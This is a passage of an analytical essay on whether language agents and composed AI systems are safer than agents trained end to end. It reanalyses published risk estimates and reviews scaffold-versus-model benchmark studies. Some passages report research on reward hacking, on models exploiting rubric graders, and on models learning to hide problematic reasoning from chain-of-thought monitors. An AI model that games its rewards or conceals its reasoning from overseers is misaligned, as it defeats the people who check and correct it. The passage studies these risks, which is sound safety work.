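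This was already a difficulty in 2023. The paper describes how training on human approval can make models flatter their users, and GPT-4, its usual example of a suitable model, had been trained this way. Researchers have since published work on the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note that most known cases of reward hacking were found only after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled study is impractical. They therefore rewrote a set of classic reinforcement learning safety tasks as text, so researchers can study the behaviour in language-based agents.

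The premise that an agent's plans are readable becomes weaker but still partly holds. Trained agents usually still write out their reasoning, and according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) this text reveals something about their goals. But the same paper warns that the text is an incomplete record and may drift away from natural language. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* explains that training a model not to write down problematic reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning and keep the behaviour, although earlier studies disagreed about how much reinforcement learning damages monitoring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats this lack of control as reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning text should find it harder to fool a monitor.

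One of the paper's cases illustrates the weakening. A language agent mining the seabed, out of contact with people, meets an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that the agent might dangerously carry on mining, as a person might. They still expect its behaviour to be interpretable, because it would write down reasons for its choices. A trained agent would probably write down reasons too, but people reading its log would have less ground for believing that those reasons explained what it did.

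The premise that weights are frozen is the most instructive case, because it is still true but now supports the safety argument much less. The training methods described earlier change the weights before release, and developers still seem to usually leave them fixed while a customer's agent works. In the paper, this is supposed to mean that an agent would have to hide a secret long-term plan in memory. That follows only if the model starts with no relevant aims, because a tendency learned in training is present in every call and doesn't need to be stored in memory. Fixed weights are therefore no longer a reason to rule out secret aims, though this doesn't show that trained agents have them.

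A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper made a similar objection at the time, arguing that developers were already adjusting models based on their behaviour in fairly long tasks, which in effect informs a model that it will serve as the basis of an agent. Kirk-Giannini asked the commenter to imagine being GPT-4, answering prompts from hundreds of thousands of unrelated users and forgetting each one. Occasionally, a prompt asks for importance scores for some sentences. To manipulate the agent behind that prompt, the model would have to work out that an agent exists, form a plan, and store the plan where the model could find it again and nobody else would notice.

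That reply works well for Smallville, where one general-purpose model handled small, separate requests. The commenter answered that developers would train special versions of models to act as agents and supply them with context from memory, which is much closer to what happened. An agent's prompt has to describe the tools the model can use, and the model's training consists largely of using them, so developers can hardly keep it from knowing that it drives an agent.

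As for structure, a scaffold still runs the loop, but the model has learned much of the planning that Smallville's program prompted for step by step. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* does not object to complex systems that call a language model many times, but it raises concerns about developers using reinforcement learning to make the underlying model more capable. On that view, the most important premise is about training pressure, and a reviewer who checked only structure would approve a system that had lost the property the safety argument relies on.

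### What the risk figures assume

The economic premise matters most when Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini turn to numbers. They start from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which divides the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises and gives each a probability, conditional on the ones before it. Because they ask about the risk once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, they use only the last four. In their summary these are:

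- Building AGI with an acceptably low chance of seeking power is much harder than building similar AGI without that safeguard (0.4).
- Some AGI systems then meet inputs that lead them to seek power (0.65).
- This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity (0.4).
- The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (0.95).

They judge that language agents reduce the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second moderately, and make little difference to the last. They illustrate this with two readings. In the strong one, "very substantially" means a 90% cut and "moderately" means a 50% cut. In the modest one, the cuts are 50% and 25%.

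| Reading | Alignment much harder | Power-seeking occurs | It disempowers humanity | That is a catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.099 |
| Strong | 0.04 | 0.325 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Modest | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.019 |

The paper offers these as illustrations and says precise probabilities are difficult to assign. Its overall judgement is a reduction of about one order of magnitude, which lies between the two readings.

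They also say that the revised figures already include their judgement of how likely people are to deploy language agents. That makes it possible to work backwards and ask how likely deployment would have to be. The calculation that follows is a reanalysis of their figures, not one they made, and it rests on an assumption: if people don't deploy language agents, the risk stays at 0.099. Write *p* for the probability of deployment. Then:

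overall risk = *p* × (risk with language agents) + (1 − *p*) × 0.099

Suppose, as generously as possible, that the risk with language agents is zero. The second term alone must then be no larger than the revised figure:

- Strong reading: (1 − *p*) × 0.099 ≤ 0.0005, so *p* is at least 99.5%.
- Modest reading: (1 − *p*) × 0.099 ≤ 0.019, so *p* is at least about 81%.

The paper's overall judgement of a tenfold reduction would need a deployment probability of at least 90%. If language agents carry any risk of their own, the required probability is higher. With a remaining risk of 0.01, for instance, even the modest reading needs about 90%.

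The zero-risk results don't depend on Carlsmith's numbers. If language agents are supposed to divide the overall risk by *k*, then *p* must be at least 1 − 1/*k*, whatever the baseline. This is useful because Carlsmith's estimates were tentative. He estimated a risk of about 5% by 2070 from his six premises, his sensitivity tests ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

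A few reasonable-looking reductions imply near-certain deployment because the reductions depend on each other. Suppose *p* is 90% and language agents always make alignment easy where people deploy them. Then the chance that alignment is much harder falls from 0.4 to 0.04, as in the strong reading. But if alignment is much harder, we must be in the 10% of cases where people built something else. The later reductions don't apply there, because there are no language agents to produce them. The product is 0.04 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.01, which is twenty times the figure in the paper. Carlsmith had warned that people make this kind of error because they find it hard to imagine fully updating on the earlier premises, and so treat the premises as less closely related than they are.

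The assumption behind the reanalysis could be wrong in either direction. Language agents might help people monitor other AI systems even if they never became the main kind, which would lower the risk in the remaining cases. But Carlsmith's figures presumably average over many ways of building AI, some of them fairly safe. Excluding the safe ones would leave a risk above 0.099.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave four reasons to expect language agents to be deployed. They argued that language agents were more capable than rival architectures, citing an agent that did well in Minecraft, that language agents were easier to use, that governments and customers prefer systems they can understand, and that the safety benefits would attract investment. These reasons support a forecast that language agents would be common, but I doubt they could have supported 99.5%, and even 81% looks high given what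 Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conceded.

They expected language agents to be very good at reasoning in words, but said these agents may struggle with tasks that call for know-how or experimentation. If reinforcement learning agents performed better, developers would have an incentive to invest in those instead. Their reply to this concern was that designers could build mixed systems, in which a language agent plans and separate modules use reinforcement learning for narrow tasks, such as learning to use a particular tool.

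That would have preserved most of their premises if reinforcement learning had stayed at the edges of the system, but it didn't. OpenAI's deep research agent, for example, learned to plan its searches through reinforcement learning, so the training affected the part that the reply had reserved for readable reasoning.

The authors could also answer that deployment is partly a choice, since they urged researchers to put resources into language agents to make them more common. Kirk-Giannini later stated the comparison without a forecast in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, proposing that an alignment strategy probably helps if a safe outcome is more likely with it than under a baseline, such as AI research continuing at its normal rate without it. The reanalysis does not affect that claim, but a funder would still need a separate estimate of how likely people are to adopt the strategy.

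### How the exercise goes wrong

A premise is easiest to miss when it is part of a definition. When the forum commenter questioned whether an agent's memory would have to be in readable English, Kirk-Giannini replied that this is "part of what it is to be a language agent". Under that definition, the substitution test can never make the premise fail, because an agent with unreadable memory does not count as a language agent. Each condition added to the definition makes the safety claim easier to defend but the economic premise harder to defend, because fewer real systems qualify. A reviewer should list each condition in the definition as a separate premise and ask how many of the agents in use meet it.

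Premises can also disappear when one argument borrows from another. Carlsmith assigned 80% probability to the premise that there will be strong incentives to build AI that plans and understands how power works. Part of the remaining 20% covered the possibility that collections of modular, specialised systems would do the work instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the arrival of AGI, which they think of as an agent pursuing long-term plans, so their version leaves out this possibility. Ought and Drexler hoped for something close to it, but anyone checking only the four borrowed premises would not find it.

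Counting the marks is also a mistake, because the total depends on how the argument is divided into premises. The table above separates the natural-language goal from the absence of a reward function. Someone else might reasonably combine them, which would change the number of failures but not the argument. Carlsmith noticed the same problem with probabilities. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the final estimate. Using very few premises has the opposite problem, because it can hide how many things have to go right.

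Premises that hold may also have effects that the original argument left out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set aside deliberate misuse and considered only loss of control. In 2024, the philosopher Inchul Yum objected that systems that are easier to direct are also easier for malicious people to direct. Kirk-Giannini agreed that misuse is a serious risk, but replied that Yum had to show that the added harm would outweigh the reduced risk of losing control. The dispute also applies to trained agents, since they too take instructions in plain English. A reviewer who tested only the premises in the 2023 paper would have no reason to raise it.

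Finally, a failed premise doesn't make the conclusion false. Trained agents might be safe for reasons nobody had in mind in 2023. One commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* considered models that reason in a chain of thought markedly better for alignment than plain language modelling. Someone who wants to rely on that claim needs a new argument with its own premises about training pressure, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's confidence was in a different kind of agent.

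## Why composed systems were expected to stay competitive

A safer design protects people only where they use it, and they may not use a composed system that costs more, runs more slowly or does worse work than a trained agent. These disadvantages make up the competitiveness gap. The people who proposed composed systems in 2022 and 2023 knew about this problem, and several of them gave reasons why the gap would stay small or why composed systems would be more competitive than trained agents.

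### The reasons

Ought's main argument was that the data needed for end-to-end training, a score for each finished result, is much harder to collect for some tasks than for others. For multi-decade forecasting, policy, institutional planning and alignment research, Ought judged that collecting such scores was "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Scores are plentiful for keeping people watching videos or persuading someone in a short conversation, so a developer who could train only on outcomes would get AI that was good at persuasion and poor at policy. A developer who could split a thirty-year forecast into steps that people can judge today would have a product that outcome-trained rivals couldn't match. On this argument, building a system from such steps makes it more capable, so developers don't have to sacrifice capability for safety.

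Uesato and colleagues similarly concluded from their experiments with school mathematics that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, while process feedback suits most others. Cotton-Barratt expected the same kind of division within commercial work. He thought training might push AI past human level in software engineering fairly early, because success is easy to measure, but that a task like building a profitable company would offer too little data to train on for some time.

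Ought also expected designs to become entrenched, because an organisation with tools, staff and habits for one way of building AI finds it hard to switch to another. Process-based systems had a head start, since most software in 2022 used little machine learning, and mainly for small, separate steps such as ranking. Ought also thought these systems could reject changes that would make their parts less distinct. But it thought entrenchment favoured outcome-based systems much more, and noted that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process. Ought didn't need process-based systems to win everywhere, though. It expected that people would probably switch to them for the most important uses if early advanced AI caused trouble and developers already knew how to build good ones.

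A commenter on Ought's post offered an economic reason. A company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images straight into motor commands. Or it could join a general vision network to a general action network, with a shared description of objects between them. Joining general networks is likely to be much cheaper, because many other products can share the cost of training them. If training the general parts costs *T* and *N* products share them, the modular design is cheaper when

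*T* ÷ *N* + extra running cost < cost of training a dedicated system

The commenter added the condition that training must cost more than running. The inequality shows why, since *T* ÷ *N* shrinks with every new product but the extra running cost does not.

Drexler reasoned from how people organise large projects. Building a factory or developing a drug takes several skills over a long period, and somebody must be accountable for each part. He argued that merging planning, decisions, execution, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would be expensive, and that any gain in simplicity would be "illusory". In *Role Architectures* he added that extra roles cost very little with language models, because a company pays for a cross-check in computer time rather than salaries. A defender of his model thought the extra hardware would be worth paying for wherever the customer faces consequences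 for a mistake.

Training a leading model takes enormous computing resources, but a small team can write a scaffold around someone else's model, so Herd expected individuals and small firms to contribute. He also expected improvements to make each other more effective. For example, a memory of past tasks helps an agent more if the agent can first identify the difficult part of its present task and search for that. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that people had invested far less in scaffolds than in models, so easy gains probably remained. He also saw no natural ceiling, since a scaffold can in principle contain any program, though he admitted that he was guessing about the returns.

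Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected buyers' and governments' preference for understandable systems to push new products towards language agents regardless of performance. They drew a comparison with law, where investigators detect hiring discrimination or police misuse of force partly by asking people to explain what they did. Ought had similarly hoped that future norms and laws, perhaps resembling existing rules on algorithmic transparency, would favour process-based systems.

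### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known counterargument is older than all of these proposals. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin".

Sutton argues that researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in what they know about a problem is one of the few ways to improve a system. But the cost of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. The built-in knowledge then complicates the system and makes the extra power harder to use. He says that building in knowledge always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and a method based on search or learning eventually overtakes the hand-built system.

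He gave several examples. Programs based on massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later discarded their hand-designed features. The four-step literature review seems to be a similar case, since its steps are based on how people believe a careful reviewer thinks.

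In all of these cases, however, results are easy to score. A program can tell who won a game of Go, and researchers can compare a transcript or an image label with the correct one. Ought thought the results of long-term work would be hard to score. The bitter lesson and the argument from scarce data could therefore both be right, and how much they conflict depends on how many valuable tasks become easy to score.

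It is also hard to say in advance which designs count as hand-built. Conjecture used Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, as its example of laborious human engineering, while Sutton used it as an example of computation beating human knowledge. Both descriptions are fair because Deep Blue relied on human knowledge less than its rivals did but more than AlphaZero later did. A design that wins today because it is simpler than its competitors can therefore still lose to an even simpler design.

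Ought conceded much of this. It called the history of machine learning "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning" and admitted that nobody knew how to make structured systems competitive again on standard benchmarks in vision and language processing. It still hoped that other tasks would turn out differently.

Drexler replied in *Role Architectures* that the bitter lesson concerns how people design and train models, not how they apply them. One general model can fill every role, so a simple training method is compatible with an elaborate workflow. He wrote that "a universal model would not imply a universal prompt". This was a good reply while developers trained a model first and designed the workflow afterwards, but it became much weaker once they trained models on complete tasks, because training can then change the workflow too.

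Cotton-Barratt accepted that an agent built purely for performance would probably not have transparent internals, but he thought developers could direct their computation towards transparent designs. A language model could propose many readable scaffolds, and an automated search could keep the ones that work best. This might be faster than searching every possible scaffold, because human language contains a lot of knowledge about which structures tend to work. He also thought early choices could become fixed, as DNA has persisted even though it may not be optimal, because so much else builds on it. Researchers could likewise insist on transparency while they improve everything else, and maintain translation tools if models develop a more efficient language for communicating with each other.

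Parts of his reply have proved correct. Developers now improve scaffolds automatically, but methods such as Co-Harness also train the model, so the computation goes into both. Cotton-Barratt himself warned that a lot of automated selection of scaffolds on one fixed set of tasks might produce an agent that pursues goals not stated in the messages it passes to itself. His first reply to the bitter lesson therefore works safely only if the search is limited or the tasks are varied, and competition discourages developers from limiting the search. The comparison with DNA has held up better, since trained agents still mostly write their reasoning in ordinary language, although the separate roles that were supposed to come with readable text have not lasted nearly as well.

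### How checkable tasks supplied the missing outcomes

Ought described the tasks without outcome data as "long-horizon", which can mean that the work takes a long time or that people must wait a long time to learn whether it succeeded. A vaccine forecast might take a day to write and thirty years to check. A difficult software repair might take an agent hundreds of steps, but the project's tests could run in a minute, so repairs can produce far more outcome data than forecasts. The argument from scarce data holds for work whose results come late, but not for long work that can be checked quickly, which includes much of software engineering.

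Developers use such checks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program called a verifier scores each attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main areas. Algebra software or a proof assistant can check mathematics, unit tests can check code, a database lookup can check factual answers, and games have winners. Slightly simplified, training minimises

loss = −(average verifier score) + β × (distance from the reference model)

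The distance is a statistical measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. Once a person has written a problem and a way to check the answer, the model can attempt it thousands of times. Process supervision, by contrast, needs a judgement on the steps of each new attempt, either from people or from a model trained to imitate them. Uesato and colleagues had already found that outcome feedback needed fewer labels when the only goal was a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1's large gains in mathematics came from outcome rewards.

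A quick check can still measure the wrong thing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says the main advantage of verifiers is that they leave no learned reward model to fool, but mentions one remaining failure, in which a solution passes the check without being correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats this as a general hazard and rates tasks by the gap between the check and the real goal. It rates the gap as small for mathematics with a single right answer, small to medium for code, where tests may be weak, medium for answering questions by search, and large for how an agent conducts its search and for badly designed web tasks.

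The scoring of short answers shows how a gap arises. A common score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer to a question about iron supplements is "no benefit in men", and the agent answers "benefit in men". Precision is 3/3 and recall is 3/4, so F1 is about 0.86 even though the answer means the opposite. A developer could fix this example with a better check, but a check for whether an agent had looked in the right places would be harder to write. Ought chose literature review as its test case, which is one of the areas where automatic checks are still poor.

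### Where the signal is still missing

Verifiable rewards are useful only for tasks with a verifiable answer (*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, 2026). For other tasks, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubrics directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. For the iron question, a rubric might require the report to give the dose, cite randomised trials, mention side effects, distinguish people with a deficiency from those without, and state the size of the effect. If a grading model weights these criteria equally, a report that meets four of the five earns 0.8. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that combined rubric scores for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones, which worked better than either alone.

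Rubrics apply factored cognition to grading. A grader answers small, separate questions about a report, much as Ought wanted separate model calls to answer small questions about each study. The agent that wrote the report is still a single trained model, but splitting up the judgement has helped extend outcome training to tasks that Ought expected it couldn't handle.

It may not work well on those tasks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied training on medical and scientific questions. With a weak grader, rewards rose a lot, but separate reference graders did not confirm the gains. The weak grader gave credit for meeting part of a compound criterion, or for content that an answer only implied, and the model exploited these errors more as training went on. Stronger graders reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Better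 grading also could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Where the rubric left out important kinds of failure, graders using it preferred the trained model, while judges working without it preferred the model from before this training. Those judges could also be wrong, but the disagreement makes a rising rubric score weak evidence of better work.

| Kind of work | Wait for a result | What developers can train on | Main weakness |
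|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with one right answer | Seconds | Matching the answer | Misread or cut-off answers |
| Software repair | Often minutes | Tests | Tests that miss faults |
| Short answers found by search | Seconds, given a reference answer | Word overlap with the reference | Credit for wrong or imprecise answers |
| Medical advice and research reports | Often long, or never clear | Rubrics | Grader errors and missing criteria |
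| Multi-decade forecasts and policy | Years or decades | Judgements of the reasoning | Convincing reasoning that turns out wrong |

Ought's premise still holds in the table's last row, but composed systems may not win there. They need people who can judge the steps, and good judgement of steps is also hard to verify when nobody knows the result. An agent trained on mathematics, code and web research might also transfer its skills to forecasting, so it could compete without any outcome data from long-range forecasts. A list of verifiable domains cannot settle whether this happens. Developers would have to compare composed systems and trained agents of similar cost on the same forecasts, probably starting with questions that resolve within months.

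Many companies lack a usable signal even for ordinary work. In a survey of 27 AI product companies, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that 63% had little confidence in whether model updates improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria. Such a company would struggle to train an agent end to end on its own task. But it can still buy a model that someone else trained on tasks with better signals, so it won't necessarily choose a composed system instead.

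### How the other reasons have held up

Ought was right that designs become entrenched and that this would mostly favour outcome training. Software frameworks for training models inside their scaffolds make each further project of that kind easier. No one seems to have seriously tested the idea of a process-based system that protects its own structure. Ought's fallback, that people would switch to process-based systems after early trouble, is also untested. It depends on practical knowledge of those systems, which has probably grown slowly if work on factored cognition had dwindled by 2023, as Roger's account suggests.

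The commenter was largely right about the economics of sharing training costs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and examined 20 cases through interviews, found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models without adjusting the weights. Many products do share the cost of one component, but that component is a general model that performs most of each product's work, and its developer may have trained it on whole tasks. The commenter had imagined parts with narrower jobs, such as vision, and wondered whether a fine-tuned general model would be as safe as a process-based system. Sharing costs gave companies a reason to reuse models without giving developers a reason to keep those models simple or readable.

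Drexler's expectation of separate, accountable roles has held in part. The same study found that 68% of production agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. These figures show that companies kept people in charge of many decisions, but not whether they did so for Drexler's reason. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest development problem, and *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes the tight limits to models not yet being reliable enough to work alone for long. If that is the whole explanation, companies will relax the limits as models improve, and some may have done so since the 2025 survey. If Drexler was right, some limits will stay, just as companies still audit the accounts of competent accountants.

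Scaffolds did turn out to be worth improving, as Herd and Cotton-Barratt expected, and measured gains have sometimes been large. They were also cheap to invent, but this helped agents in general and gave no lasting lead to composed systems, whose structure people could follow. If a small team finds a better way to manage an agent's memory, the developer of a trained agent can copy it and then train a model to use it. Herd had allowed for something like this when he wrote that the continued development of large models might eclipse the approach.

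The claim about buyers is the hardest to judge. A preference for explanations helps composed systems only if trained agents can't satisfy it. Many customers may be content with the citations and reasoning summary that OpenAI's deep research agent provides, even if the summary leaves out what actually led to the conclusion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument depends on a stronger preference, for explanations that account for the system's behaviour, and buyers can't easily tell which explanations do. A fair test would offer customers a readable system and a better-performing opaque one, and measure how much performance they gave up for readability. Surveys of how companies build agents don't measure this. If buyers lack the stronger preference, governments could still require such explanations, but composed systems would then survive because of the law rather than because they compete well.

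### Questions for a new claim of competitiveness

Someone who proposes a safer design and expects people to keep choosing it should be able to answer the following:

1. What is the comparison? The rival should be the best trained agent that the same money, computing power and waiting time could produce. Beating a bare model without tools shows very little.
2. How long does it take to find out whether the work succeeded? This is separate from how long the work takes. If the answer arrives within minutes, developers will probably train on it.
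3. Could somebody build a check that is good enough to sell? A rubric that rewards some bad reports may still produce an agent that customers like. A flawed signal can be a serious safety problem and hardly a commercial one.
4. Does the advantage grow or shrink with more computation? A result at one scale can't answer this. The proposer should compare the designs at several scales and report the trend, because Sutton's pattern starts with a real short-term gain for the hand-built system.
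5. Can a competitor take the useful part and leave out the safe part? Memory systems, planning prompts and general components are all easy to reuse in an agent trained end to end.
6. Who will refuse an improvement that makes the system harder to understand? The answer should name a person or institution that loses something by accepting it. A design document that tells future maintainers to preserve the structure doesn't give them a reason to.
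7. Do users want the restrictions, or do they put up with them because current models make mistakes? One way to find out is to see whether they keep the restrictions on tasks where the models have become reliable.
8. How much performance have buyers actually given up for the safer design? Purchases are better evidence than statements in favour of transparency, and a purchase counts only if a stronger alternative was available at a similar price.

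## Measuring how much an agent owes to its scaffold

Several of the reasons for expecting composed systems to compete depend on the scaffold around a model continuing to add a lot of ability. Researchers can test this by changing the model and the scaffold separately and comparing how much each change improves the agent.

### The crossed experiment

The basic experiment runs an earlier and a later model in both a simple and an elaborate scaffold, on the same tasks. The success rates in this table are invented:

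| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Later model | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Gain from the model | 30 points | 20 points | |

The interaction is the difference between the two scaffold gains:

interaction = (55 − 50) − (35 − 20) = −10 points

A negative interaction means the later model gains less from the elaborate scaffold than the earlier one does, perhaps because the later model has learned to plan without being prompted. If the interaction is positive, the later model gains more, which might happen if its developer trained it with that scaffold.

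When the effects of the scaffold and the model interact, the scaffold's share of an agent's improvement depends on which improves first. The best agent in the table scores 35 points more than the worst. The scaffold accounts for 15 of those points (43%) if it improves first, but only 5 (14%) if the model does. A study that tests only one order will find only one of these shares.

Other choices in the design also affect the result:

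- Two versions of the same pretrained model isolate the effect of later training. Models from different generations may also differ in size and data.
- An elaborate scaffold often makes many more model calls. The simple scaffold should get the same budget, which it could spend on more attempts or longer reasoning.
- Scores near 100% have little room to rise. Some researchers therefore compare log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. A rise from 50% to 65% is larger in points than a rise from 80% to 90%, but smaller in log-odds (0.62 against 0.81). The sign of an interaction can therefore depend on the scale.

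### Scaffold gains converted into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put different improvements on a common scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computing power *C* gets a better score with some enhancement, and an unenhanced model would need *C′* to reach that score, then

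compute-equivalent gain = *C′* ÷ *C*

They used results from other papers rather than running their own experiments. Their main scaffold estimate is for LATS, which has a model propose several next steps, try them, reflect on failures and explore the most promising branches. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 in this scaffold beat GPT-4 prompted with only a few worked examples. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much computing power to train, so the scaffold's benefit was probably equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

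LATS used up to 80 times the computation of a single answer, because it explored up to eight levels with five candidates at each level and two model calls per candidate. GPT-4 did not get a similar budget. The comparison also covers only two cells of the crossed table: the earlier model in the elaborate scaffold and the later model in the simple one. It shows that a scaffold could make up for roughly one generation of training, but not whether GPT-4 would have gained as much from LATS.

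For question answering, the same method gave a gain of about 400, but this came from extending a line through two data points, and Davidson and colleagues called it very uncertain. They also estimated that OpenAI's instruction training gave a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions, but none on many other language tasks. A large ratio can mean that extra pretraining does little for the task. The measure also leaves out many of the cases where scaffolds matter most, such as running chemistry experiments, because a model without a scaffold can't do the task at all and there is no score to compare.

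### Improving the model first, then the scaffold

In March 2024, METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, published a more direct comparison on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and research questions. It began with the raw pretrained version of GPT-4 in a basic scaffold, then replaced it with the versions that OpenAI had trained further. The success rate rose from 5±2% to 30±6%, which METR reports as a gain of 26 percentage points. METR then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold with better prompts and more tools. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at each step and a second model chose among them. The success rate rose another 8 points to 38±6%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

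This is probably the clearest early evidence that training mattered more than scaffolding, but METR improved the model first and never ran the raw model in the elaborate scaffold. It therefore measured the scaffold gain only for a model that had already learned to follow instructions and use tools, which corresponds to the 5 points in the invented table, not the 15. Even the 8 points came partly from training, because METR had trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

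METR listed reasons its estimates could be too high or too low. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so better prompting might shrink the 26 points. Its choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the differences between agents. But the estimates could be too low because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, had left many obvious techniques untried, and expected substantial room for improvement. Two popular open-source scaffolds, including AutoGPT, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so extra structure can also reduce performance.

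In February 2026, METR tested whether the scaffolds that companies build for their own models beat METR's general-purpose ones. It compared them by time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and then looks at the result. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which is closer to a composed system. In Triframe, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the scaffold carries one out.

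METR then repeatedly resampled its results and counted how often each scaffold performed better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

The company scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively and METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. METR also did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had specialised for Codex. METR's preliminary results suggest that which scaffold works better may depend on the model, since Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

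### Evidence that scaffolds matter more

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), using a public leaderboard that reports the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several sets of agent tasks. The leaderboard usually runs each model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the particular tasks, so it has results for many combinations of model and scaffold.

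Changing the scaffold sometimes cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. Gundlach and colleagues compared this with two years of falling prices, since they had found that the price of a given level of performance drops about tenfold each year. They also tested what predicted an agent's score. The price of a run and the benchmark alone accounted for about 52% of the variation in log-odds. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's.

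This is consistent with METR's first study, because the share of variation that a factor explains depends on how much the factor varies in the data. All 18 models came from leading developers, and none seems to have been a raw pretrained model like the one that scored 5% for METR. Including such models would probably have increased the share explained by the choice of model. The analysis also holds price constant, which removes some of the difference between a large, expensive model and a small one.

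The interactions between models and scaffolds are perhaps the more useful result. On one set of scientific tasks, a scaffold that let agents debug their own work made every model tested cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, switching to a specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Two models picked at random had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order in both scaffolds, compared with 50% if the two rankings were unrelated.

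Gundlach and colleagues cautioned that most comparisons used a single general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and that the specialised scaffolds may have been overfitted to their benchmarks. They also had too few results over time to tell whether scaffolds were becoming more or less important. Claude Opus carried out the data analysis under their guidance.

### One model in two scaffolds

The largest recent scaffold effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% in another called the Provider Adapter. Those headline scores come from different settings for how hard the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

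| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The effect of reasoning effort depends strongly on the scaffold. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the standard scaffold but less than one in the Provider Adapter, partly because the Provider Adapter's scores are already close to 100%. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting.

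The standard scaffold carries forward the visible notes Astra chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compresses long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same change for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded Sol's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long, so Sol had to keep relearning the game. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

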